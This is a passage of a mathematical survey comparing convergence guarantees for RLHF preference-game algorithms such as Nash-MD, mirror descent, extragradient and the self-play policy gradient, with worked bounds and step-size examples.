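$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) + \eta\left[\frac12 - P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^\mu)\right] + 2\eta^2.$$

The bracket is never positive, because the equilibrium policy's payoff in the penalised game is at least 1/2 against every opponent. The step size shrinks as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, which gives the bound above.

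With a single turn, the dependence on $\mu_{\min}$ comes from MTPO's proof, not from the algorithm. MTPO starts at the reference and uses the same schedule of step sizes, so the calculation at the start of the section applies and $\tau u_t(y)$ stays between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to every entry of $\delta$ does not change the step, so $u_t(y)$ can replace the log-ratio. Then $\delta(y) = \eta\left[P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tau u_t(y)\right]$ lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, the error is at most $2\eta^2$, and the rest of the proof gives MTPO the same bound as Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues attribute Nash-MD's good behaviour to the structure of the game, in which the payoff is linear in each policy apart from a KL penalty. The calculation supports this explanation but also shows that mirror descent benefits from the same structure without the blend.

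Conversations with several turns are harder because the value of an early reply includes the penalties that the policy will incur later, and these can differ greatly from one reply to another. Blending does not remove these later penalties. Shani and colleagues also analyse MTPO-τ, a version of their algorithm that blends as Nash-MD does, and their bound for it still contains $\mu_{\min}$ and the number of turns $H$.

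One can avoid $\mu_{\min}$ here too, but the limit on the log-ratios then doubles with each earlier turn. At the last turn no later penalties remain, so the log-ratios stay within $1/\tau$ and the penalty within 1. One turn earlier, values can range from $-1$ to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the limit is $2/\tau$. By the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, it is $512/\tau$. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a related argument, in which the reference cancels when one divides the probabilities of two penalised best replies, so their ratio does not depend on how rare a response is. But the ratios multiply from turn to turn, and the paper's lemma keeps the product below $e$ only by requiring a strong enough penalty.

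Counting each token as a turn does not help, because the MTPO bound grows with the cube of the number of turns. The minimum mass becomes the probability of a single token, which might be one in a million, but with 400 tokens the bound still takes about four trillion steps to fall to 0.1.

Experiments have not settled whether the minimum mass $\mu_{\min}$ matters in practice. In a task where one model teaches another, MTPO-τ won 56% of its comparisons with MTPO. Shani and colleagues suspect that blending helped by producing more varied conversations to learn from. The bounds for both algorithms contain $\mu_{\min}$, so this result is not evidence about its effect.

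### The bounded log-ratio assumption in INPO

Instead of deriving a limit on log-ratios, one can assume it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced INPO, which fits each mirror descent step directly to a set of comparisons. Their analysis assumes a number $B$ such that

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right| \le B$$

for every response in the support of the reference and every policy that can arise during the run. With $C = \max(B\tau, 1)$, they prove that the last policy satisfies

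$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_T) \le \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

A large $B$ makes this guarantee weak. If log-ratios could reach 200 at $\tau = 0.05$, $C$ would be 10, and the bound would take 12.8 million steps to fall to 0.1, compared with 128,000 steps when $C = 1$.

Zhou and colleagues object that the INPO paper does not verify the assumption, and that it is not straightforward to verify or enforce, citing the proofs in another paper. The objection is fair, because the assumption concerns the algorithm's own output, and a convergence theorem should prove how that output behaves. In the main text of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues support the assumption only by noting that earlier analyses of RLHF also made it.

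For exact updates, however, the theorem holds without the assumption. INPO starts at the reference, and its exact update is the simultaneous mirror update, so the calculation at the start of the section gives $B = 1/\tau$ whenever $\eta\tau \le 1$. The theorem's step sizes meet this condition, so $C = 1$.

INPO's guarantee for the average policy also depends on the reference's minimum mass. The bound grows with $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the largest possible divergence from the initial policy, and $D = \log 1/\mu_{\min}$ because training starts at the reference. This dependence too is avoidable. To bound the duality gap, the proof only needs to consider penalised best replies, which have a divergence of at most $1/\tau$ because a player can always play the reference and incur no penalty. In the example of the 400-token response, setting $\tau = 0.05$ reduces the bound on the divergence from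 277 to 20.

The objection carries more weight for INPO as people actually run it, with a neural network that fits each step approximately. Suppose each fitted update misses the correct log-probabilities by up to $\kappa$. The same averaging argument then limits log-ratios to

$$\frac1\tau + \frac{2\kappa}{\eta\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, $\eta = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the limit rises from 20 to 60. For a long response, an error of 1 in the total log-probability is small, and the penalty is too weak to stop such errors from accumulating over many steps. The training loss also does not guarantee that $\kappa$ is small for every response, because INPO draws its comparisons from the current policy and so rarely tests the fit on responses that the policy seldom gives.

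Tiapkin and colleagues allow for optimisation error in their analysis of a different method and prove the bound they need. The divergence of the final policy from the reference is at most $(1 + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon})/\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the error, and the spread of its log-ratios has a similar bound of order $1/\tau$.

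## Choosing an update rule when win rates are known exactly

When there are only finitely many responses, and not too many, a developer can compute every response's win rate against any policy. Training then needs no sampling and no neural network, and the main decision is how to turn win rates into the next policy. Four rules for the penalised game fit one template, in which $\nu_t$ is the opponent at step $t$:

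$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\log\mu + \eta\,P\nu_t.$$

Each step adds $1-\eta\tau$ times the current logits, $\eta\tau$ times the reference logits, and $\eta$ times each response's win rate against the opponent $\nu_t$. If the opponent is the policy itself and the logits stop changing, the template becomes the equilibrium formula.

The opponent largely determines how big a step a rule tolerates. With $\pi^*$ for the penalised equilibrium and $K_0$ for the initial divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_0)$, the guarantees after $T$ steps are:

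| rule | opponent | step size | bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **online mirror descent** | current policy | $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2 + 1/4)$ | $(1-\eta\tau)^T K_0$ |
| **magnetic mirror descent** | current policy | $\eta \le 4\tau$ | $(1+\eta\tau)^{-T} K_0$ |
| **Nash-MD** | blend of current policy and reference | $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$ | $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ |
| **extragradient** | trial policy one step ahead | $\eta \le 1/(\tau+3)$ | $(1-\eta\tau)^T K_0$ |

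### Mirror descent and magnetic mirror descent

Online mirror descent on the penalised game plays against the current policy. It is the simultaneous mirror update, which uses the slope of the penalty at the current policy. Magnetic mirror descent, a rule by Sokota and colleagues that Wang and colleagues brought to preference games, puts the whole penalty into the step:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left[P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\right].$$

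The reference acts as a magnet that attracts every new policy. In logits, the solution is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\theta_t + \eta\tau\log\mu + \eta\,P\pi_t}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

This is the template with $\eta/(1+\eta\tau)$ in place of $\eta$, so the two rules produce the same policies when their step sizes are converted this way. For example, at $\tau = 0.1$, a magnetic step of 0.4 is the same as an ordinary mirror descent step of about 0.385.

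Because the rules are equivalent, the convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent also covers online mirror descent. With a small enough fixed step, plain mirror descent on the penalised game converges linearly. Published comparisons do not reflect this. Zhou and colleagues list online mirror descent as converging only on average, but list MTPO, which is the same rule when there is a single turn, as converging in the last iterate. Munos and colleagues also did not expect self-play to converge in the last iterate, although they too mention the result for MTPO.

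A short calculation shows why the step must be small. Subtract the equilibrium formula from the magnetic update, then take the inner product with $\pi_{t+1} - \pi^*$. The result is

$$(1+\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1},\pi_t) - \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1},\pi^*) + \eta\left\langle \pi_{t+1}-\pi^*,\, P(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})\right\rangle.$$

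The two subtracted divergences help convergence, and only the last term can hurt it. That term exists because the win rates still refer to $\pi_t$ after the player has moved to $\pi_{t+1}$. It also grows with the distance from the equilibrium, so the penalty has to offset it. The subtracted divergences are large enough to do this whenever $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, and each step then divides $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t)$ by at least $1+\eta\tau$.

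Here $L$ is the constant from the theorem by Sokota and colleagues. It never needs to exceed 1/2 in a preference game, because a win probability differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2. Setting $L = 1/2$ gives the limit of $4\tau$ in the table.

$L$ can be much smaller when preferences are nearly transitive. The last term contains only differences between policies, so the subtraction used earlier for best-reply steps also works here, and $L$ becomes the largest remaining entry of the preference table. Koriyama and Liang likewise state that mirror descent converges exponentially at a rate set by the non-transitive part of the preferences. For three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 1 and 2, $L$ is about 0.027. At $\tau = 0.01$, this raises the step limit from 0.04 to about 14 and cuts the number of steps that guarantees a tenfold fall in the divergence from about 5,800 to 18. A developer has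 to know $L$ to use such a large step, and Koriyama and Liang warn that computing it exactly can be hard when there are many responses.

### Nash-MD and its shrinking steps

Nash-MD plays against $\pi_t^\mu$, the blend in which the reference has weight $\eta\tau$. The idea of Munos and colleagues is to improve against this more cautious opponent while staying close to it. Their proof, most of which appeared in the discussion of minimum reference mass, ends with the inequality

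$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

Each step removes a fraction $\eta_t\tau$ of the divergence and may add up to $2\eta_t^2$. With a fixed step size, the bound stops falling when these amounts are equal, at a divergence of $2\eta/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.332$, this limit is about 66, which guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 requires a step size of 0.0005, at which each step removes only 1/200,000 of the divergence.

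Munos and colleagues instead shrink the steps, with $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$. At $t = 0$ this gives $\eta_0\tau = 1$, so the first term disappears and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_1) \le 2/\tau^2$ wherever training started. Now write $B_t$ for $8/(\tau^2(t+1))$, and suppose that the divergence after $t$ steps is at most $B_t$. The next step removes a fraction $2/(t+2)$ of the divergence and adds at most $2\eta_t^2$, which is less than a fraction $1/(t+2)$ of $B_t$. What remains is less than

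$$\frac{t+1}{t+2}\,B_t = B_{t+1},$$

so the bound also holds one step later. It holds after the first step, because $2/\tau^2$ is below $B_1$, and by induction it holds for every $t \ge 1$.

The shrinking steps are necessary for the rule itself, and not only for the proof. Suppose $\eta$ is fixed, and write $\rho_t$ for the blend at step $t$. Substituting one update into the next gives, up to a constant,

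$$\log\rho_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\log\rho_t + \eta\tau\log\mu + \eta(1-\eta\tau)\,P\rho_t.$$

This is online mirror descent with step size $\eta(1-\eta\tau)$ in a game whose penalty strength is $\tau/(1-\eta\tau)$. If the blends converge, they converge to the equilibrium for this stronger penalty, and the policy converges to the best reply to that equilibrium at strength $\tau$. In general, neither limit is the equilibrium the developer wants. As $\eta$ shrinks, the two penalty strengths approach each other and the error disappears.

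Wang and colleagues write that the geometric mixture in Nash-MD lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees. This is wrong for the tabular rule, because the theorem covers exactly that mixture. They also object that Nash-MD reaches only the penalised equilibrium. That is correct, but it is equally true of the other rules here as long as the reference and $\tau$ stay fixed.

### Extragradient and the implicit update

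The harmful term in mirror descent comes from using win rates against the old policy. An *implicit update* would use win rates against the new one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\log\mu + \eta\,P\pi_{t+1}.$$

Subtracting the equilibrium formula and taking the inner product with $\pi_{t+1}-\pi^*$ now leaves no preference term at all, because $\langle \pi_{t+1}-\pi^*, P(\pi_{t+1}-\pi^*)\rangle = 0$. Hence

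$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t)$$

for any step size up to $1/\tau$. The difficulty is that $\pi_{t+1}$ appears on both sides, so one has to solve an equation at every step. At $\eta = 1/\tau$ the old logits drop out and the equation is the equilibrium formula itself, so a single implicit step would mean solving the whole game.

Extragradient replaces the unknown $\pi_{t+1}$ with an estimate. It takes an ordinary mirror descent step to a trial policy, computes the win rates against that policy, and then goes back and updates from the original point:

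$$\theta_{t+1/2} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\log\mu + \eta\,P\pi_t,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\log\mu + \eta\,P\pi_{t+1/2}.$$

The second update has to start from the policy from before the trial step, because starting from the trial policy would make the rule two steps of mirror descent. Cen and colleagues proved in 2021 that this rule, which they called the predictive update, converges linearly in games of this kind. Zhou and colleagues named their version for preference games EGPO and extended the analysis to noisy win rates and to the duality gap.

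To see why the estimate is good enough, write $\hat\pi$ for the trial policy and take the inner product with $\hat\pi-\pi^*$. The preference term again vanishes, and rearranging gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1}) ={}& (1-\eta\tau)\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi_t)\right] - \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\\ &- \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1},\hat\pi) + \eta\left\langle\pi_{t+1}-\hat\pi,\,P(\hat\pi-\pi_t)\right\rangle.\end{aligned}$$

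The last term measures the error of the estimate. It depends only on the move from the current policy to the trial policy and the move from there to the next policy, whereas the harmful term in mirror descent depends on the distance to the equilibrium. The divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi_t)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1},\hat\pi)$ measure the same two moves, and they outweigh the error once $\eta$ is below a constant. The penalty doesn't have to offset the error, so the step size need not shrink with $\tau$.

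Zhou and colleagues set the step-size limit at $1/(\tau+3)$ so that one theorem also covers noise, the trial policy and the duality gap. This limit is stricter than necessary for the inequality above when win rates are exact. Their proof bounds the entries of the preference table by 1, but subtracting 1/2 from every entry halves that bound without changing anything else. The same argument then works for any step size up to $1/(\tau+1/2)$, which is nearly six times their limit when $\tau$ is small.

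A small divergence from the equilibrium does not guarantee that the policy is hard to beat. For extragradient, Zhou and colleagues also bound the duality gap in the penalised game by

$$\left(\frac2\tau+\frac4\eta\right)(1-\eta\tau)^T K_0.$$

At $\tau = 0.01$ and $K_0 = 1$, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 2,300 steps, compared with about 700 for the divergence. No similar result was derived for Nash-MD, because the Nash-MD theorem bounds the divergence in only one direction.

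A developer who wants the equilibrium of the original game can use extragradient with a weak penalty, setting its strength $\tau$ by Zhou and colleagues' rule. With 1,000 responses and a uniform reference, their bound guarantees a duality gap of 0.01 in the original game after about 131,000 steps. The bound for plain self-play, from the earlier discussion of averaging, guarantees the same gap after about 1.1 million steps, and only for the average policy.

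### The guarantees in numbers

How many steps guarantee a divergence of 0.1 from the penalised equilibrium? For every rule except Nash-MD, the answer depends on the starting point, and the following figures assume $K_0 = 1$ and the largest step size in the first table:

| penalty $\tau$ | Nash-MD | mirror descent, ordinary or magnetic | extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 59 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 5,800 | 700 |
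| 0.001 | 80 million | 580,000 | 6,900 |

When the penalty is ten times weaker, extragradient needs ten times as many steps and the other rules need a hundred times as many. At $\tau = 0.1$ the trial step gives no advantage in these bounds, and it doubles the work per step because extragradient computes win rates twice.

Assuming an initial divergence of 1 can be optimistic. If training starts at the reference, the divergence can be as large as $1/(2\tau)$, which is 50 at $\tau = 0.01$. The extragradient bound then requires about 1,900 steps.

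All these numbers are upper limits for the worst possible preferences, so they do not measure how fast the rules are. Rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference shows how far the two can differ. The stability method used earlier for mirror descent gives, for one step of each rule, these factors on a small deviation from equilibrium:

| rule | factor |
|---|---|
| **mirror descent** | $1-\eta\tau \pm 0.289\,\eta i$ |
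| **Nash-MD** | $(1-\eta\tau)(1 \pm 0.289\,\eta i)$ |
| **extragradient** | $(1-\eta\tau)(1 \pm 0.289\,\eta i) - \eta^2/12$ |

At $\tau = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.332$, close to the theorem's limit for extragradient, the factor has length 1.001 for both mirror descent and Nash-MD, so they spiral outward and the deviation doubles in roughly 550 steps. For extragradient the length is 0.992, so the deviation halves in 87 steps. The difference comes from the term $-\eta^2/12$, which points straight back toward the equilibrium, like the correction in the optimistic update.

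Mirror descent and Nash-MD do converge with smaller steps. At $\eta = 0.12$, which is about the best value for both, the divergence near the equilibrium falls tenfold in about 1,900 steps. The guarantee for mirror descent is therefore about three times too cautious in this game, while the one for Nash-MD is more than 400 times too cautious. A developer who ranked the rules by their bounds would conclude that Nash-MD is over a hundred times slower than mirror descent, but here they are equally fast. (The example flatters Nash-MD in one respect. The reference is also the equilibrium, so the error that a fixed step size normally causes doesn't show.)

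Extragradient with $\eta = 0.332$ takes about 145 steps, or 290 computations of the win rates, to achieve the same tenfold fall. With $\eta = 1.96$, just within the looser limit for exact win rates, it takes about 8 steps. The published step-size limit can therefore slow convergence more than the choice of rule does.

### Simulations on random games

Zhou and colleagues compared several rules on randomly generated games with 10 responses. They drew the win probability for each pair uniformly between 0 and 1 and the reference logits from a standard normal distribution. Every rule used exact win rates and a separate logit for each response. They measured the duality gap in the penalised game, down to one in a million. They did not test magnetic mirror descent, but online mirror descent serves as a proxy for it.

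The results varied with the penalty:

- At $\tau = 0.1$, online mirror descent did about as well as extragradient. Zhou and colleagues infer that the trial policy was already very close to the next policy, so that correcting it changed little.
- At $\tau = 0.01$, extragradient was among the fastest rules.
- At $\tau = 0.001$, where the game is closest to the one without a penalty, extragradient had its largest advantage.

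Nash-MD converged linearly at first, then levelled off at a larger gap than the best rules reached. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theorem by Munos and colleagues, whose bound does not shrink to zero when the step size is fixed. A likely and more specific cause is that the simulations fixed the reference's weight in the blend at 0.125, whereas the theorem sets it to $\eta\tau$. By the substitution shown earlier, the opponent then settles at the equilibrium for a penalty of $\tau/0.875$, which is about 14% stronger than intended, and smaller steps cannot remove this error.

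In rock-paper-scissors with the rock-heavy reference and $\tau = 0.1$, this error makes Nash-MD with a blend weight of 0.125 settle at about $(0.335, 0.385, 0.280)$ instead of the penalised equilibrium, which is about $(0.350, 0.366, 0.284)$. The duality gap of this policy in the penalised game is about 0.0017, which is small for most purposes but far above one in a million.

Another version, Nash-MD-PG, replaces the mirror descent step with an ordinary gradient step on the logits. It converged only when $\tau$ was large. This fits the earlier calculation that such gradient steps correct rare responses extremely slowly, although the simulations did not separate this cause from others.

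Zhou and colleagues used the same step size for every rule at each value of $\tau$, which favours the rule that tolerates the largest steps. They report 0.1, 0.02 and 0.0002 for the three penalties, from largest to smallest, but do not say whether these are values of $\eta$ or learning rates for the optimiser. They are more likely learning rates, because if $\eta$ were 0.0002 at $\tau = 0.001$, extragradient would need more than 11 million steps to guarantee a tenfold fall in the divergence. Their formula converts the three learning rates to $\eta = 0.4$, 0.8 and 0.08.

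In rock-paper-scissors, mirror descent converges at these penalties only for $\eta$ below about 2.14, 0.24 and 0.024. The first step size is well below its limit, and the other two are more than three times theirs. Random games with 10 responses have different limits, but the simulations fit this pattern, with mirror descent performing about as well as extragradient at the strong penalty and worse at the weak ones. Part of extragradient's advantage at weak penalties may therefore come from step sizes too large for mirror descent. Even with a suitable step size, mirror descent would still need many more steps, as the figures for $\tau = 0.01$ show.

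## Training a neural policy from sampled comparisons

Developers cannot apply the exact updates from the previous section to a language model, because they require the win rate of every possible response and a separate logit for each. Instead, developers sample a few responses from the current model, ask a judge which it prefers, and adjust parameters that all responses share.

Estimating every win rate by sampling would take a very large number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues prove that with noisy win rates the extragradient rule still converges linearly, but only to within a divergence of $4\sigma^2 \log(3|\mathcal{Y}|)/\tau$ from the equilibrium, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in each win rate. With 1,000 responses and $\tau = 0.05$, reducing this bound to 0.1 could take about 1,600 comparisons per response for each of the two updates in a step, or 3.2 million comparisons per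 step.

### The self-play policy gradient

It is much cheaper to estimate only the direction in which the parameters should move. In the 2026 version of their paper, Tiapkin and colleagues analyse the simplest method of this kind, the *self-play policy gradient*. It draws two responses, $y$ and $y'$, from the current policy and asks the judge to compare them once. Let $p$ be 1 if the judge prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. The method then computes an *advantage*,

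$$A = p - \frac12 - \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\mu(y')}\right],$$

and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac12\,\mathrm{clip}_{[-M,M]}(A)\,\left[\nabla\log\pi(y) - \nabla\log\pi(y')\right],$$

where clipping replaces any advantage outside the range from $-M$ to $M$ with the nearer limit.

A positive advantage makes $y$ more likely and $y'$ less likely. Suppose the judge prefers $y$ and $\tau = 0.1$. If the log-ratios of $y$ and $y'$ are 3 and 1, the advantage is 0.3. If they are 8 and 1, the advantage is $-0.2$, so the update makes $y$ less likely even though the judge preferred it, because the policy has already raised its probability too far.

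Without clipping, the average of these directions is the exact gradient of the penalised payoff against a fixed copy of the current policy. Using two responses also reduces the noise. The penalties cancel if the policy has drifted so far that both log-ratios are near 200, but not if only one log-ratio is extreme, so the method needs clipping.

Clipping biases the gradient, but a moderate threshold does not move the equilibrium. At the penalised equilibrium, $\tau$ times the difference between two log-ratios equals the difference between the two win rates, which is at most 1. No advantage at the equilibrium exceeds 1.5 in absolute value, so clipping at $M = 1.5$ has no effect there.

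### The equivalence with online IPO

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) looks quite different, since it is a least-squares loss. Its online version draws both responses from the current policy and minimises the average of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\mu(y')} - \frac{p - 1/2}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

The loss pushes the log-ratio of the preferred response to exceed that of the other by $1/(2\tau)$. With the sampled responses held fixed, the derivative of the squared loss is $-2A/\tau$ times $\nabla\log\pi(y) - \nabla\log\pi(y')$, so a gradient step on this loss is a self-play policy gradient step with a different learning rate and no clipping. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two methods agree on average, and Tiapkin and colleagues point out that they agree for every sample.

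The paper's formula for the advantage gives the target $(p-1/2)/\tau$, but its online IPO loss uses $p/(2\tau)$. If $p$ is 0 or 1, as the paper defines it, training on that loss would solve a game with twice the intended KL penalty.

Fitting pairwise differences leads to an equilibrium even when preferences are cyclic and no set of log-ratios can match every pair. Minimizing the loss gives the best overall fit, with each pair weighted by how often the current policy produces it. At this minimum, the errors for a fixed response $y$ against responses $y'$ drawn from $\pi$ average to zero. The log-ratio of $y$ therefore equals $P(y \succ \pi)/\tau$ plus a constant, which is the equilibrium formula.

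The update depends on the distribution from which the pairs are drawn. In the tabular setting, pairs from the current policy give the ordinary gradient step on logits, in which a factor of $\pi(y)$ slows the correction of rare responses. Drawing the pairs uniformly from all responses, and using each response's win rate against the current policy in the target, removes this factor and gives exactly a mirror descent step. Zhou and colleagues use an online IPO loss in this way, so each half of an extragradient step takes one gradient step.

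They wanted to avoid *nested optimisation*, in which each new policy is the minimiser of a separate loss. A developer training a neural network can take only a few gradient steps on each loss, and the remaining errors accumulate. But the alternative requires uniform samples, which Tiapkin and colleagues consider impractical for language models. A uniformly random string of tokens is almost always gibberish, so an implementation has to approximate uniform sampling with more plausible text, which makes the equivalence with mirror descent inexact.

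### The convergence theorem and its condition on the penalty

The payoff is concave in the policy's probabilities but not in a network's parameters, so gradient steps could stall far from the equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the squared length of the gradient is at least $2m$ times the exploitability in the penalised game, so the gradient can be small only when exploitability is small. Their theorem also assumes that the absolute changes in the policy's probabilities sum to at most $G$ times the distance the parameters move, and that the payoff's curvature in the parameters is at most $L$.

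If $\tau m \ge G^2$, the exploitability after $t$ steps with exact gradients is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\gamma m}{2}\right)^t$$

times its initial value, for any learning rate $\gamma$ up to $1/(2L)$. If the first assumption holds only approximately, some exploitability remains. With sampled gradients, the bound falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$ and holds with high probability, provided that the learning rate shrinks as $1/t$ and the batches grow in proportion to $t$.

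The condition $\tau m \ge G^2$ is there because the best reply moves when the policy moves. A small step along a gradient $g$ improves the payoff against the *old* policy by about $\gamma\|g\|^2$. But exploitability depends on the best reply to the *new* policy, and this change can cost up to half the product of two distances:

- The distance from the old policy to the new one is at most $G\gamma\|g\|$.
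- The distance from the policy to its best reply is at most $\sqrt{2S/\tau}$, where $S$ is the exploitability. With a weak penalty, the best reply can be far away even when it gains very little.

By the first assumption, $S$ is at most $\|g\|^2/(2m)$. The cost is therefore at most

$$\frac{\gamma\|g\|^2}{2}\cdot\frac{G}{\sqrt{\tau m}},$$

which is no more than half the improvement when $\tau m \ge G^2$.

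The batches also have to grow because the best reply moves. When gradient descent has a fixed objective, gradient noise adds an error proportional to $\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and shrinking the learning rate can control this error. Here the noise also moves the policy relative to its best reply, which adds an error proportional to $\gamma$. Smaller steps do not remove this error, so larger batches are needed to reduce the noise.

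### How the rarest responses affect the threshold and the clipping level

With a separate logit for each response, the gradient almost vanishes in the direction of a rare response. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore add an operation after each step that raises very small probabilities to a floor, which depends on the reference policy, and they prove that this never increases exploitability. The value of $m$ shrinks with the square of the lowest probability that the floor allows.

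The resulting thresholds for $\tau$ are very high. The paper's constants, with the floor chosen as favourably as the proof permits, give these values:

| reference policy | smallest $\tau$ covered |
|---|---|
| two responses, 50% each | about 7 |
| three responses, one third each | about 13 |
| two responses, 1% and 99% | about 111 |

At $\tau = 7$, no response can be more than about 15% more likely at the equilibrium than under the reference. The theorem therefore covers only games in which the penalty is so strong that the learned policy can barely differ from the reference.

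For neural networks, the condition on the penalty strength $\tau$ is $\tau \ge \sqrt2\,M_g^2/m_F$. $M_g$ is the largest possible length of the gradient of a log-probability, and $m_F$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the policy. The eigenvalues add up to at most $M_g^2$, so with $d$ parameters the smallest is at most $M_g^2/d$, and the condition requires $\tau \ge \sqrt2\,d$. For a network with a million trainable parameters, it would require a penalty strength above 1.4 million.

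The clipping level is much less sensitive to rare responses. To keep the bias in the gradient below $\epsilon$ in the tabular setting, the theorem sets

$$M = \frac12 + 2\tau\log\frac{2\sqrt2\,\tau(1+\mu_{\min})}{\mu_{\min}\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $M$ is about 2.1 if the rarest response has a reference probability of one in a hundred, and about 3.9 if it is one in a million. The logarithm still grows with response length. For a response of 400 tokens, each with a reference probability of 1/2, $M$ is about 28 at $\tau = 0.05$, and clipping at that level removes only the most extreme advantages.

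Training on many prompts makes this worse, since the reference's smallest probability, $\mu_{\min}$, may be far lower on some prompts than on others. If only the average of $\log^2(1/\mu_{\min})$ over prompts is finite, the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target exploitability. Reducing exploitability tenfold then takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons instead of 100. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate returns if the average of $1/\mu_{\min}$ is finite, which is a stronger requirement.

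### Whether the condition is necessary

Tiapkin and colleagues give two different answers about whether the method needs the stability condition. After the theorem, they write that this is unclear and that the condition could be an artefact of the proof. They cite small rock-paper-scissors experiments as evidence that exploitability may not fall steadily when $\tau$ is small, which in their view rules out last-iterate convergence. Later, they call similar curves from a larger synthetic experiment "a direct demonstration of a necessity of the stability condition".

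The first answer is closer to the truth, but a stronger claim holds, which is that the condition is not necessary in general. With two responses, the best reply does not depend on the opponent, so it stays the same throughout training. Self-play is then gradient ascent on a fixed function with a single stationary point. With exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, it converges for any positive $\tau$, although the theorem requires $\tau$ to be at least 7.

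Training on rock-paper-scissors can also converge without meeting the theorem's condition $\tau \ge 13$, at least near the equilibrium, even though the best reply changes with the policy. With a uniform reference, a gradient step on the logits with learning rate $\gamma$ acts there like a mirror descent step of size $\gamma/3$. By the earlier stability limit, training converges locally at $\tau = 0.1$ for any $\gamma$ below about 6.4, but at $\tau = 0.01$ the learning rate must be below about 0.7. An experiment that weakens the penalty without also lowering the learning rate can therefore become unstable for a reason unrelated to the theorem's condition.

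Exploitability can also rise during a run that converges, so a non-monotone curve does not rule out convergence. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, $\tau = 0.01$ and the rock-heavy starting policy $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$, exact mirror descent with $\eta = 0.03$ is within the limit that guarantees convergence. Yet exploitability in the penalised game rises from about 0.115 to about 0.12 over roughly the first 60 steps, because the policy circles the equilibrium as it approaches.

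The question remains open for neural networks. The penalty may well have a lower limit when the network's parameters cannot represent every policy, but the experiments do not show what it is.

### A second penalty toward a recent policy

If self-play needs a strong penalty, one can add a temporary one that does not change the answer. The *proximal point method* works in rounds. In round $k$ it keeps the fixed penalty toward $\mu$ and adds a second penalty, of strength $\tau'$, toward the policy $\pi_k$ from the end of the previous round. The payoff of this *proximal subgame* is

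$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_k) + \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\pi_k).$$

The two penalties equal a single penalty of strength $\tau + \tau'$ toward a blended policy proportional to $\mu^{\tau/(\tau+\tau')}\,\pi_k^{\tau'/(\tau+\tau')}$. Each subgame is therefore an ordinary penalised game, and a large enough $\tau'$ satisfies the theorem's condition. When the policy stops changing between rounds, the gradient of the second penalty is zero, so the result is the equilibrium for the original $\tau$. COMAL, a related method, updates the reference itself, with the goal of reaching the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

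Solving a subgame exactly is the same as taking an implicit update with step size $1/(\tau+\tau')$. That update was the ideal that extragradient approximates with one trial step. Tiapkin and colleagues approximate it with many self-play gradient steps, and prove that after $k$ rounds

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k) \le \left(1+\frac{\tau}{2\tau'}\right)^{-k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_0) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{\tau^2},$$

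where $\varepsilon$ measures how far each subgame is from being solved. A stronger second penalty makes each subgame easier but slows progress between rounds.

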